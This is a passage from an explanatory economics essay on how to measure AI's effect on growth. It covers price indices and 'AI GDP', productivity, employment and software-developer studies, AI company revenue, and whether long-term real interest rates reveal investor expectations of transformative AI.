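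The last row of the table adds improvements in the AI itself. For inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests, Korinek and McKelvey used prices from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. They grouped models by their scores on standard tests, called benchmarks, and tracked the lowest price in each group. The price of a token, a piece of text about as long as a word, fell by 97% a year, so a dollar bought 35 times as many tokens each year. But the models' benchmark answers also became 2.2 times as long each year, so a dollar bought about 16 times as many answers (35 divided by 2.2), which is a fall in price of 94% a year. Spending grew almost 2.5-fold, so the quantity of inference grew about 39-fold.

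Training improved more slowly. Each year, the amount of computing roughly tripled and the computing needed to train a model of a given ability fell by about two thirds. Together these imply roughly ninefold annual growth. The totals in the table weight inference and training equally.

The equal weighting is an assumption, because there is almost no public data on how companies divide their chips between the two. If inference took 30% of the computing in both years, production would have grown by about 1,700% in 2025, and if it took 70%, by about 2,900%. Korinek and McKelvey also assume that sellers' margins stayed the same. If AI companies had cut their prices from 1.5 times the cost of computing to 1.2 times, part of the fall in price would have come out of profit, and inference would have grown about 31-fold instead of 39-fold. Output would still have grown extremely fast under either change.

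The most important assumption is that benchmark scores measure value. A cheap model can match an older one on a test and still be less useful at work. Conversable Economist points out that extra speed and power may also be worth less and less to users. Korinek and McKelvey accept that better scores don't necessarily bring equal gains in value, and note that people also use powerful models for trivial tasks.

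### An island of machines

Korinek and McKelvey use the same data to calculate what they call AI GDP. They imagine that all data centres and AI laboratories are on an island that trades with the human economy. AI GDP is the island's exports of AI services plus its investment in new models, minus its imports of electricity and human labour. The island also imports chips, but these count as both investment and imports, so they cancel out.

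For 2025, this gives $110 billion of training plus $164 billion of AI services, minus about $12 billion for electricity and $11 billion for labour. The result is $251 billion, close to the revenue of American passenger airlines and up from $42 billion in 2023. The services figure assumes a 50% markup over the cost of computing, and the labour cost is also a rough assumption.

Real AI GDP grew by about 2,600% a year and reached $31.2 trillion in 2025, measured in 2023 dollars, which is about as much as US GDP. AI was clearly not producing as much value as all American workers and machines. The figure is so large because it gives heavy weight to prices from 2023, when the same answers cost far more. It is useful for measuring how fast AI capacity is growing, but adding it to ordinary GDP would make no sense.

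### One year with several growth rates

The choice of prices would matter even if every dollar of AI production were final output. Suppose AI production grew by 2,000%, or 21-fold, between 2024 and 2025, and nothing else in the American economy changed. GDP in 2024 was about $29.3 trillion.

| Prices used | AI production in 2024 | AI production in 2025 | Points added to GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|
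| 2024 prices | $90 billion | $1,900 billion | 6.2 |
| 2025 prices | $10 billion | $219 billion | 0.7 |
| Fisher average of the two | – | – | 3.4 |

At 2024 prices, each answer produced in 2025 counts for as much as people paid when answers were scarce. At 2025 prices, the answers of 2024 count for only what people pay now that they are plentiful. The American accounts use the Fisher index, which multiplies the two growth factors and takes the square root:

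√(1.062 × 1.007) = 1.034

With Korinek and McKelvey's exact figure of 2,271%, the three results are 7.0, 0.7 and 3.8 points.

This gap is tiny for ordinary products. If an industry of the same size produced 10% more at prices 5% lower, its contribution would differ by less than 0.002 points between the two sets of prices. In the opening example of the island with translators and haircuts, a 20% fall in the price of a page changed growth from 25% to 22%. The gap becomes large when a price falls by almost 90% in a single year.

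The Törnqvist index, which many economists consider equally good, gives less than half the Fisher result. It multiplies AI's average share of spending (0.53%) by the logarithm of AI's growth (3.04), which comes to 1.6 points. The Fisher index also gives about 1.6 points if AI prices and quantities change steadily through the year and statisticians calculate growth quarter by quarter. Quarterly calculation helps because prices change less between one calculation and the next.

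If AI spending had been ten times as large in both years, the same events would raise GDP by 62% at 2024 prices, 7% at 2025 prices, 32% on the annual Fisher index and 17% on the Törnqvist index. The 2024-price and Fisher figures exceed the 30% threshold for explosive growth, while the 2025-price figure is below Christiano's 10% marker. In a transition this fast, two people could agree on every price and quantity and still disagree about whether growth was explosive, so a bet on growth would have to specify the formula and how often to apply it.

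These estimates don't measure how much growth the official figures missed, because most inference is an intermediate input, and a better price index for it would barely change total GDP. Suppose the $25 code generator becomes ten times as good at the same price. Valuing it at the old price, statisticians who adjust for quality record $250 of output by the AI company and $250 of inputs used up by the software designer, which cancel out in GDP. Real GDP rises only if the designer makes more or better programs and statisticians detect the change.

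Korinek and McKelvey therefore give their figures of two points for 2024 and four for 2025 as an upper bound, which would apply if every improvement in AI passed directly into final output. They do not claim that mismeasurement of AI has materially changed headline GDP so far. Earlier research found that statisticians had also missed some of the gains from computer chips and the internet, but too little to explain the slowdown in productivity growth.

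### When the hidden output might appear

They expect AI to become a larger problem for the statistics than chips or the internet were, because AI that could work without people would not be held back by human bottlenecks as those technologies were. They also think AI prices could stop falling so quickly once AI can replace workers, because buyers would then compare its price with a wage instead of with the price of last year's AI. Suppose AI services make up 0.5% of GDP and their quantity grows tenfold in a year. If the price falls by 85%, spending on them rises by half and adds 0.25 percentage points to nominal GDP growth. If the price holds steady, the same growth in quantity raises spending tenfold and adds 4.5 points.

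That jump would happen only if computing power stayed scarce, so that competition didn't push the price of AI down towards its running cost. The buyers would also have to be households, or firms whose final output grew. Recorded growth could then rise abruptly after AI had improved at a steady rate for years.

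## What have output, productivity and employment data shown so far?

US real GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). An annual rate is how much output would grow if the quarter's pace lasted a year, so output rose by about 1.1% in the three months. Much of the acceleration came from investment, which a construction boom would increase whether or not anyone was using AI well.

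Productivity data are better than output data for detecting the effects of using AI, because building data centres adds to hours worked as well as to output. The table shows growth in output per hour at American businesses outside farming, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

| Period | Productivity growth per year |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2026, annual rate | 4.9% |
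| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |
| Late 2019 to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% |
| Since early 1947 | 2.2% |

The 4.9% is the highest quarterly figure since the pandemic summer of 2020, but one quarter is a poor guide to the trend. Over the whole year, productivity grew at close to its post-war average. In 2024, when AI was less capable and fewer firms used it, productivity grew faster, by 2.7% (Marketplace, 2025).

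The figures also change after publication. BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026) gave a first estimate of productivity growth for the year to the third quarter that was 0.3 percentage points below the revised one. An AI contribution of 0.3 points would have been no larger than this revision.

Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on total productivity appears small so far, and that the recent improvement probably comes from causes that predate the spread of generative AI. They finished most of their analysis in June, before the strong third quarter. Goldman Sachs also found no meaningful economy-wide relationship between AI and productivity (Lichtenberg (2026), *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*). Estimates of what building AI adds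 to the economy are much larger. The chief economist of the investment firm Apollo put AI investment's contribution to recent American growth at about 1.3 percentage points (EconoTimes (2026), *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth*).

France's central bank surveyed about 7,000 firms in early 2026 (Genre and Parpais, 2026). Two thirds of those with at least 20 employees used generative AI, mostly in support functions, and 31% of these users reported that they had already seen productivity gains. So only about one in five firms of that size reported any gain. Aldasoro and colleagues found that countries better prepared for AI in 2023 had faster productivity growth over the next two years, though they might have had it without AI.

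### The missing comparison

Any figure for what AI has added to the American economy of 2026 depends heavily on the method used to estimate what would have happened without AI.

The simplest way to estimate AI's effect on productivity is to compare recent growth with an earlier trend. Since 2019, productivity has grown 0.8 percentage points a year faster than the 1.5% rate of 2007–2019, and 0.1 points faster than the average rate since 1947. Neither difference isolates AI's effect, because the period began about three years before ChatGPT appeared.

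Another method compares industries that use a lot of AI with industries that use little. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) did this for the United States in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*. They found that productivity had grown faster in the most exposed industries (information, finance, and professional and business services), but the trends in all the groups had been fairly steady over time, so the gap existed before generative AI and can't be evidence of its effects. However, the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that productivity in one of the exposed industries, information, has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived. If that sector produced 6% of output and its productivity growth rose by five percentage points, national productivity growth would rise by only 0.3 points.

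Comparisons between firms or industries can also make a transfer look like a gain. Suppose two law firms handle 100 cases each, and one adopts AI and takes ten cases from the other. The firm with AI now handles 22% more cases than its rival, but the total is still 200. Such comparisons can also understate AI's benefit, because the difference between two groups leaves out any gain they share.

Estimates of AI's economic effects can depend on even small modelling choices. In their main model of American industries, Highfill and Samuels found that AI raised productivity and saved inputs, but the results were less robust when they changed their assumption about when AI had become widespread.

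A randomised experiment avoids most of these problems, but experiments are becoming harder to run. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer with AI. In a later study, developers chose which tasks to submit, knowing they might have to do some without AI. One developer compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber (METR (2026)). If developers withhold the tasks AI helps with most, the experiment will understate the benefit. METR has considered shorter experiments and higher pay to get more developers to comply.

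### Twice as many pull requests

Software is the best-documented case of large gains from AI, because developers leave a record of nearly everything they do. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a medium-sized software company whose technology chief told staff in June 2025 to double their output within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues check before accepting. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

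The average developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of this increase was due to AI, He and colleagues compared developers who started using it at different times. Suppose one developer starts using AI and goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30, while colleagues whose AI use hasn't changed go from 20 to 24. The estimated gain from AI is then 25% (30 divided by 24), not 50%.

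On this basis, their main estimate is that AI made developers 1.46 times as productive by April 2026, measured in pull requests. Developers gained about 12% when they started using AI, and more as they used it more. Two alternative methods, which compare each user only with people who had not yet started, give gains of about 14% and 18%, though the 18% estimate is not statistically significant. He and colleagues think those methods understate AI's contribution to the rapid rise in early 2026. The main method could also miss benefits that reached everyone at once, such as automated code review. Even with complete records from one company, it is hard to say whether AI raised output by about 14% or 46%.

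The extra pull requests seem to be real work. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers were not just splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The gain was about 44% in newer parts of the code, but only 12% in parts from before 2022, where it was not statistically significant.

Code review became the bottleneck, because the company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests with only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while AI reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. Developers did not reverse more changes than before, but He and colleagues had no measure of the added code's value to customers. The company also gave its developers unlimited access to AI tools, so its gains are probably larger than a typical firm's.

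### Software that nobody downloads

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) traced the gains further, from lines of code to finished programs, using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. By 2025 a developer with no recorded AI use might have been using it privately, so they compared each new user with a developer who had been about as active in the same week one year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of programs that complete a line of code, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

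| What the developer produces | Output with all three tools, relative to none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Seventeen times as much code leads to only 30% more releases (versions of a program that are ready for people to use), because someone still has to decide what to build, check it and launch it. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assumed in their model of bottlenecks across the whole economy.

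The number of new apps has risen since the middle of 2025 on the Apple and Google app stores, the Chrome Web Store and the software site SourceForge, sharply on two of the four. But total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen on any of them, and a growing share of new apps fails to reach even a modest audience. The extra apps may be of poor quality, or people may need time to find them.

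Developers chose when to adopt the tools, and some may have started using them just as they were about to get busier. Demirer and colleagues checked for this by applying the same method to coding tools that don't use AI. Their data also leave out software that companies write for business customers or for themselves. A bank could save a lot of money with an internal program that never appears in an app store.

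*Who is using AI to code?* (2026) gives a much smaller figure for an earlier period. It estimates that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States but raised developers' output of code by only 3.6%. Much of the AI's code presumably replaced code people would otherwise have written. The estimate also averages over people who used AI little or not at all, whereas Demirer and colleagues measured the gain for adopters.

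The estimated gain in national output depends heavily on how developers' work is measured. Software is about 2% of the American economy. If every developer's contribution rose by 180%, as commits did, output would be 3.6% higher. If it rose by 30%, as releases did, output would be 0.6% higher, or 0.2 percentage points a year over three years. Output would not rise at all if nobody used the extra software.

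### From one task to a whole firm

Outside software too, large gains on specific tasks shrink when averaged across all work. According to Lichtenberg, Goldman Sachs found productivity gains of about 30% in two specific uses of AI. A worker who is 30% more productive at a task needs about 23% less time for it. If such tasks take up 5% of all working hours, the saving is about 1.2% of hours. Spread over three years, that would add about 0.4 percentage points a year to productivity growth, provided people used the saved time for equally valuable work.

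That last condition often fails. Soto and colleagues note that speeding up a task does little for a firm whose bottleneck is elsewhere. Rinehart (2026) told the US Senate that the quality of work can also stagnate or fall when workers with AI take on too many things at once or rely on it for tasks it does badly.

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed American executives for *AI, Productivity, and Work* and found that many firms had adopted AI, but most used it lightly. The executives reported larger gains than the researchers could measure, perhaps because they were too optimistic or because they noticed improvements in products before those raised sales. Most of the gains seemed to come from innovation and higher demand rather than from cutting costs.

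### Young workers and missing jobs

AI could reduce employment before it raises output, but total employment shows little sign of this so far. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found no widespread loss of jobs in the payroll records of millions of American workers up to June 2026.

Researchers have found an employment gap among workers aged 22 to 25. In the occupations most exposed to AI, meaning those whose tasks AI can do or help with, employment of this age group was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed jobs. The gap has widened steadily since the researchers first reported it in August 2025. They found no comparable gap among experienced workers.

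The 19% is a relative figure. If both groups started with 100 workers, the exposed jobs could have fallen to 81 while the others stayed at 100, or fallen to 97 while the others grew to 120. Young people lose much more work in the first case.

Comparing two groups of young people controls for anything that affects them equally, such as a general slump in hiring, but not for a slump that was worse in exposed occupations for reasons other than AI. Technology companies, for example, hired heavily during the pandemic, and interest rates then rose quickly in 2022. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain, starting in 2022. ChatGPT was released only a month before the end of that year, so AI is unlikely to have caused the first part of the decline, though it is a better explanation for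 why the gap was still widening in 2026.

Evidence from other countries is mixed. The Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total employment. This resembles the American pattern. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026) reports that Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and that youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. The Canadian result suggests that a weak job market for young people can be mistaken for an effect of AI if researchers look only at exposed jobs.

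Highfill and Samuels found the opposite of the Stanford pattern in their main model, where AI was associated with a shift towards younger and less educated workers. Both results could be right, because Highfill and Samuels studied whole industries rather than occupations, and an industry can hire more young people overall while hiring fewer young programmers.

The largest estimate of lost jobs comes from the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US. They found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if the pre-pandemic trend had continued, according to Axios' *1m+ missing jobs* (2026). White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had gained 4.4 million jobs. The shortfall came from reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and the report named AI as a possible cause.

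This is compatible with the finding of no widespread job losses, because total employment still rose by 3.7 million. But the 1.5 million figure depends on the assumption that white-collar employment would otherwise have kept growing at its old pace. The decline also began five months after ChatGPT's release, when few firms could have reorganised around it.

Aldasoro and colleagues found a smaller effect by comparing industries. Between the third quarters of 2023 and 2025, employment grew about 0.8 percentage points less in the American industries most exposed to AI than in the least exposed. They also found that unemployment rose an average of 0.75 points in the countries best prepared for AI and stayed flat in the others, but this is also weak evidence about AI. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concludes that studies can't yet determine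 the total effect, partly because too little time has passed.

BLS figures show that output rose by 2.6% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while hours worked rose by only 0.2%. Workers' share of output also fell to 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. We would expect figures like these if AI were already replacing many workers, but slower population growth and profits that were high for reasons other than AI could also produce them. With productivity growth of 2.4%, AI is unlikely to have had a large effect unless productivity would otherwise have grown unusually slowly.

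### Electricity, computers and the J-curve

Productivity figures can stay weak for decades after a powerful technology arrives. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but the economic historian Paul David found that electricity did little for American manufacturing productivity until the 1920s. Factories at first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, which let them arrange machines in the order of the work and move into cheaper single-storey buildings.

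Computers followed a similar course. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth then rose from about 1.5% a year to nearly 3% in the mid-1990s, and fell back to 1.5% about a decade later.

In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson attribute part of the delay to how statisticians count investment. A new technology often requires firms to retrain staff and redesign their work. This is an investment because it takes time now and raises output later, but GDP mostly leaves it out. In the example below, a firm has 100 employees who each produce $100,000 a year. Ten of them spend years 2 and 3 reorganising the firm around AI. All 100 then do ordinary work and are 10% more productive.

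| Year | Sales | Uncounted value of reorganising | Measured output per employee | True output per employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 million | – | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 2 | $9 million | $1 million | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| 3 | $9 million | $1 million | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| 4 | $11 million | – | $110,000 | $110,000 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% and later rises by 22%, although true productivity rises by only 10% and never falls. On a graph, measured productivity roughly traces the letter J. Statisticians understate productivity growth while firms are making the hidden investment and overstate it when the investment pays off.

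The same reasoning limits how much growth the statistics could now be missing because of the J-curve. In year 3 the firm is still reorganising, but its measured growth of zero is correct because its uncounted investment has stopped increasing. For measured growth to be a percentage point too low three years in a row, American firms would have to raise their annual uncounted investment by a total of about 3% of GDP, or $900 billion. That is nearly four times the share of GDP they spend on data centres and hardware factories. Since Carollo and colleagues found that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, reorganisation on that scale seems unlikely. The statistics could plausibly be missing a few tenths of a point.

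A simpler explanation for the weak figures is that the gains are small. The figures alone can't settle the matter, because someone who believes in the J-curve can always say that the payoff is still to come. Better evidence would be a growing productivity gap between industries that use AI heavily and those that don't, which Soto and colleagues recommend watching. Genre and Parpais found that French firms expect larger productivity gains over the next three years. If those gains don't appear by 2029, the argument that the payoff is only delayed will be weaker.

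Baily, Byrne and colleagues think generative AI will raise the level of productivity, but note that its effect on growth depends on how quickly it does so. AI may spread faster than electricity did because firms don't need new buildings to use it, and it could help them reorganise. But if reorganising takes ten years and AI goes from useful to transformative in three, which is Davidson's best guess, productivity could still be in the dip when transformative AI arrives.

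Two economists have a $400 bet on American productivity growth in the 2020s. Erik Brynjolfsson, who co-wrote the J-curve paper, wins if it averages more than 1.8% a year, and Robert Gordon, who is sceptical that new technology will bring another boom, wins if it doesn't. Growth has averaged 2.3% so far, so Gordon needs it to average less than about 0.8% a year for the rest of the decade. But the bet doesn't depend on what causes the growth, so Brynjolfsson could win even if AI contributed very little.

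### What AI companies earn

AI companies' revenue has grown far faster than productivity. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that its annual revenue rate was $14 billion, up from about $1 billion at the start of 2025. OpenAI reported a rate of more than $20 billion at the end of 2025, up from $2 billion two years earlier. The two companies' latest rates add up to only about 0.1% of American GDP, and much of the revenue comes from firms that use AI as an intermediate input.

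This revenue makes it possible to judge a bet on coding assistants that Yudkowsky and Christiano considered in 2021 but never made. Christiano expected annual revenue to start below $10 million and roughly double every year, while Yudkowsky would have bet on jumps. Doubling every year from $10 million in 2021 gives $160 million in 2025 and $320 million in 2026.

Actual revenue was many times higher than Christiano had forecast. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, reached a rate of $1 billion a year in November 2025, six months after its general release, and more than $2.5 billion by February 2026. An increase from $10 million to $2.5 billion is about eight doublings in four and a half years, or one every seven months. These figures exclude all competing products.

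Claude Code's revenue in its first six months looks like a jump, but the product joined an existing market. Microsoft said in July 2024 that its coding assistant, GitHub Copilot, was already a bigger business than all of GitHub had been when Microsoft bought it in 2018, which would mean at least $200 million to $300 million a year. Another coding assistant, Cursor, also passed $1 billion a year in November 2025. Revenue for the whole market therefore grew perhaps seven- to tenfold in 16 months. That is faster than doubling every year, but the growth was a steep climb spread over several products rather than a single jump.

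Yudkowsky was closer on this question, though this is a modest success because his view also allowed for years of stagnation. Christiano's broader expectation that AI would earn a lot of money well before it was decisive was more accurate than his numerical forecasts.

AI companies' revenue can also grow much faster than their customers' output. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code per developer rose from $42 to $856 between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose by about 70%.

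## Could financial markets or other indicators give earlier warning?

Revenue, productivity and GDP figures measure past activity. Bond prices depend on what investors expect over the next 10 or 30 years, so they could react to transformative AI well before it affects output. The most useful indicator is the long-term real interest rate, the interest rate minus expected inflation. If a bond pays 5% and investors expect 2% inflation, the real rate is about 3%. Several governments sell inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices, so their market yields show real rates directly.

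In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in an online essay that long-term real interest rates would be high if investors expected transformative AI soon. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save, because extra money is worth more to them now. People who expect to be dead by then have little reason to save either. In both cases the supply of savings shrinks, and borrowers must offer higher rates to attract what is left. The argument applies to both slow and fast takeoffs, as long as the change comes before the bond matures.

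### The interest-rate rule

Economists summarise this reasoning in a formula:

r = ρ + γg + δ

- r is the real interest rate.
- ρ is impatience, the extra return people want simply for waiting a year.
- γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer.
- g is the expected growth of consumption per person.
- δ is the yearly risk of death, which here means the risk that AI kills everyone.

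Chow and colleagues set ρ to 1% and γ to 1. With those settings, an extra dollar next year is worth about 77 cents today (1 divided by 1.3) to someone who will be 30% richer by then. That person will lend a dollar only if they get back at least $1.30, plus about a cent for waiting.

| Expected growth | Yearly risk of extinction | Real rate if γ is 1 | Real rate if γ is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 3% | 5% |
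| 30% | 0 | 31% | 61% |
| 2% | 5% | 8% | 10% |

When Chow and colleagues wrote their paper, the American 30-year real interest rate was 1.6%, and no real rate in their data had ever exceeded 5%. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or investors were making an enormous mistake.

The 31% figure is based on the assumption that everyone is certain of explosive growth. Suppose instead that the real rate would be 1.5% without AI, and that investors see some chance that money will be worthless to them before the bond matures, because they will be dead or immensely rich. A 50% chance halves what they will pay for the bond. The next table shows the resulting yields, meaning the annual returns to someone who buys at the reduced price and receives the payment.

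| Chance that money becomes worthless before the bond matures | 10-year real rate | 30-year real rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 2.6% | 1.9% |
| 20% | 3.8% | 2.3% |
| 50% | 8.8% | 3.9% |

The 30-year rate is a weak test of whether investors expect transformative AI, since it would stay within its historical range even if they saw a 50% chance of transformative AI within 30 years. The 10-year rate is much more sensitive. This fits Chow and colleagues' view that investors were most clearly rejecting forecasts of transformative AI within ten years.

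### Do real rates predict growth?

Chow and colleagues compared inflation-linked bond yields in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada with growth over the following decade or more. Higher real rates usually came before faster growth. Based on the line they fitted to the data, the American 10-year real rate of 1.6% at the end of 2022 gives a forecast of 2.6% growth a year, and a rate of 2.9% would give about 4%. They warned against taking such forecasts too seriously. Growth and interest rates both drifted down for decades, so much of the pattern could come from one shared trend.

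Their evidence on the risk of death comes from individuals. When a new AIDS treatment reached parts of Malawi, people who could now expect to live longer saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These cases support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner, but they don't test how bond markets respond to a danger that threatens everyone.

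The essay became an academic paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), with a new version in June 2026. According to *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), the paper compares countries and finds that medium-term real interest rates are higher where people expect faster growth and where faster growth follows. Earlier researchers had mostly used short-term rates or rougher measures of inflation, and had found a modest or even negative relationship between growth and real rates.

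The June version also lists models in which AI-driven growth would leave real rates flat or lower them. In one, AI creates goods that nobody can buy today at any price. People could then still find an extra dollar valuable after becoming much richer, which would give them a reason to keep saving.

### Real rates in late 2026

The American 10-year real rate was 2.91% on 2 December, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). The 30-year rate rose from an average of 2.58% in December 2025 (St. Louis Fed's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* (2026)) to about 3% by August, close to an 18-year high. Real rates have risen, as Chow and colleagues said they would if investors came to expect transformative AI.

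Other causes could explain most of the rise in bond yields. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, reports that large technology companies had sold almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, twice as much as in all of 2025. The US government's deficit for the year was heading for $1.9 trillion. Investors also expected central banks to raise interest rates, and central banks had stopped buying bonds. The role of technology companies' borrowing is itself uncertain. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) notes that their bonds have begun to look riskier, so they compete less directly with government bonds for buyers.

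Analysts at the bank ING attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, and about 70% of that fifth to hopes of higher productivity (The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026)). The nominal 30-year yield rose by about one percentage point between late February and early October (Dow Jones' *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026)). If ING's proportions apply to that rise, hopes of AI productivity added about 0.14 points. With γ at 1, that corresponds to a rise of only 0.14 points in expected growth. ING also noted that the 10-year real rate reached 4% during the dot-com boom.

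We can use the arithmetic from the second table to turn the current 10-year rate of 2.9% into a rough probability that money becomes worthless within ten years. The probability is about 13% if the rate would be 1.5% without AI, 21% if it would be 0.5%, and 4% if it would be 2.5%. Nobody knows which of these rates is right, but all three probabilities are far below the roughly 50% chance that Christiano gives to an AI takeover within three years. If investors agreed with him and thought a takeover would make their bonds worthless, the 10-year rate would rise to almost 9%.

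In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin says that growth of 10% or more would certainly raise interest rates a lot, but that growth of 5% would be hard to detect in them. Real rates can therefore be used to test for expectations of explosive growth, but they would probably not reveal a long period in which AI added a percentage point or two to growth.

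### How bonds react to new AI models

In the July 2026 version of their paper, Andrews and Farboodi studied US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields on inflation-linked bonds fell too. The declines began up to three weeks before the release, perhaps because some outsiders had early access.

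To see whether this could be luck, Andrews and Farboodi measured the changes in yields around 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. After allowing for the number of different bonds they had tested, they found changes as extreme as the real ones about 4% of the time when they looked at 15 trading days on either side of each date, and 13% of the time with 30 days. The evidence is therefore weaker for a lasting effect than for a short one.

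They then sorted the releases by how Metaculus forecasts changed around each one. In 17 cases, forecasters moved their median date for general AI closer, and the fall in yields was concentrated around these releases. In the other 13, the date moved further away and yields did not change significantly. The result doesn't depend on any single release, although leaving out certain pairs or trios makes it statistically insignificant.

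Yields fell on good news about AI, which is the opposite of what the simple rule predicts if that news raises expected growth. Andrews and Farboodi discuss several explanations:

- **Lower growth or less danger:** If the rule is right and γ is 2, each release lowered expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. The extreme outcomes include both extinction and unlimited abundance. Over 30 releases this adds up to 1.5 or 2.9 points, which Andrews and Farboodi consider surprisingly large.
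- **Unequal gains:** AI may enrich shareholders while the people who rely on safe bonds expect to become poorer and save more.
- **Richer savers:** Wealthy households save a larger share of their income, so if most of the gains go to them, total saving rises.
- **Safer government debt:** Faster growth would raise tax revenue and make it easier for the United States to repay its debts, an argument that KfW (2026), a German state-owned bank, also describes. But the price of insurance against an American default showed no clear pattern around the releases.

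None of these explains why yields did not rise after disappointing releases. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that those releases were not actually bad news. On a separate Metaculus question, the probability of human-level AI before 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around the "disappointing" releases and 1.3 points around the others.

The study is decent evidence that bond investors pay attention to AI. But if yields can fall whether investors expect faster or slower growth, we can't treat the direction of yields alone as a warning.

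### A bet that pays off too late

If investors are underestimating AI, someone who knows better should be able to profit by betting that real rates will rise. If the 30-year rate rises from 3% to 6%, a bond that makes a single payment in 30 years loses 58% of its value, and anyone who bet against it makes a large profit. But the rate rises only when many other people change their minds. If they do so a week before everyone is dead or extremely rich, the profit comes too late to matter. An investor who is sure about AI but doubts that others will notice in time has no reason to make the bet.

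Believers could also push rates up by saving less, but only if there were very many of them. If the world saves a quarter of its output, it saves about $25 trillion a year. A million believers who each spent an extra $50,000 would reduce that by 0.2%. Real rates may therefore depend on what tens of millions of ordinary savers believe, even if a few traders are better informed.

This objection is weaker if AI becomes very valuable some years before money stops mattering. Investors who bought Nvidia shares early were able to profit without waiting for transformative AI. Chow and colleagues also point out that someone who expects transformative AI could borrow cheaply and spend the money now, without needing a profit later, though lenders limit how much most people can borrow. The objection is most serious for a fast takeoff, in which few people change their minds until the end. Bond markets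 are therefore most likely to give warning of a slow takeoff, when GDP would give some warning too.

### Uncertain and unequal gains

People who are unsure about their future income tend to save more as a precaution, which lowers interest rates. Suppose a worker thinks AI is equally likely to make her 30% richer or 20% poorer next year, so her expected income growth is 5%. If γ is 2 and she were certain of 5% growth, she would want a real return of about 11%. Given the uncertainty, she would accept about −6%, because a dollar would be worth much more to her if she ended up poorer.

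Chow and colleagues think unequal gains would weaken the effect on interest rates only slightly. They argue that wealthy people have more influence on financial markets, so rates would rise even if only a minority expected to become rich. They also doubt that the economy could grow by 30% a year without benefiting almost everyone.

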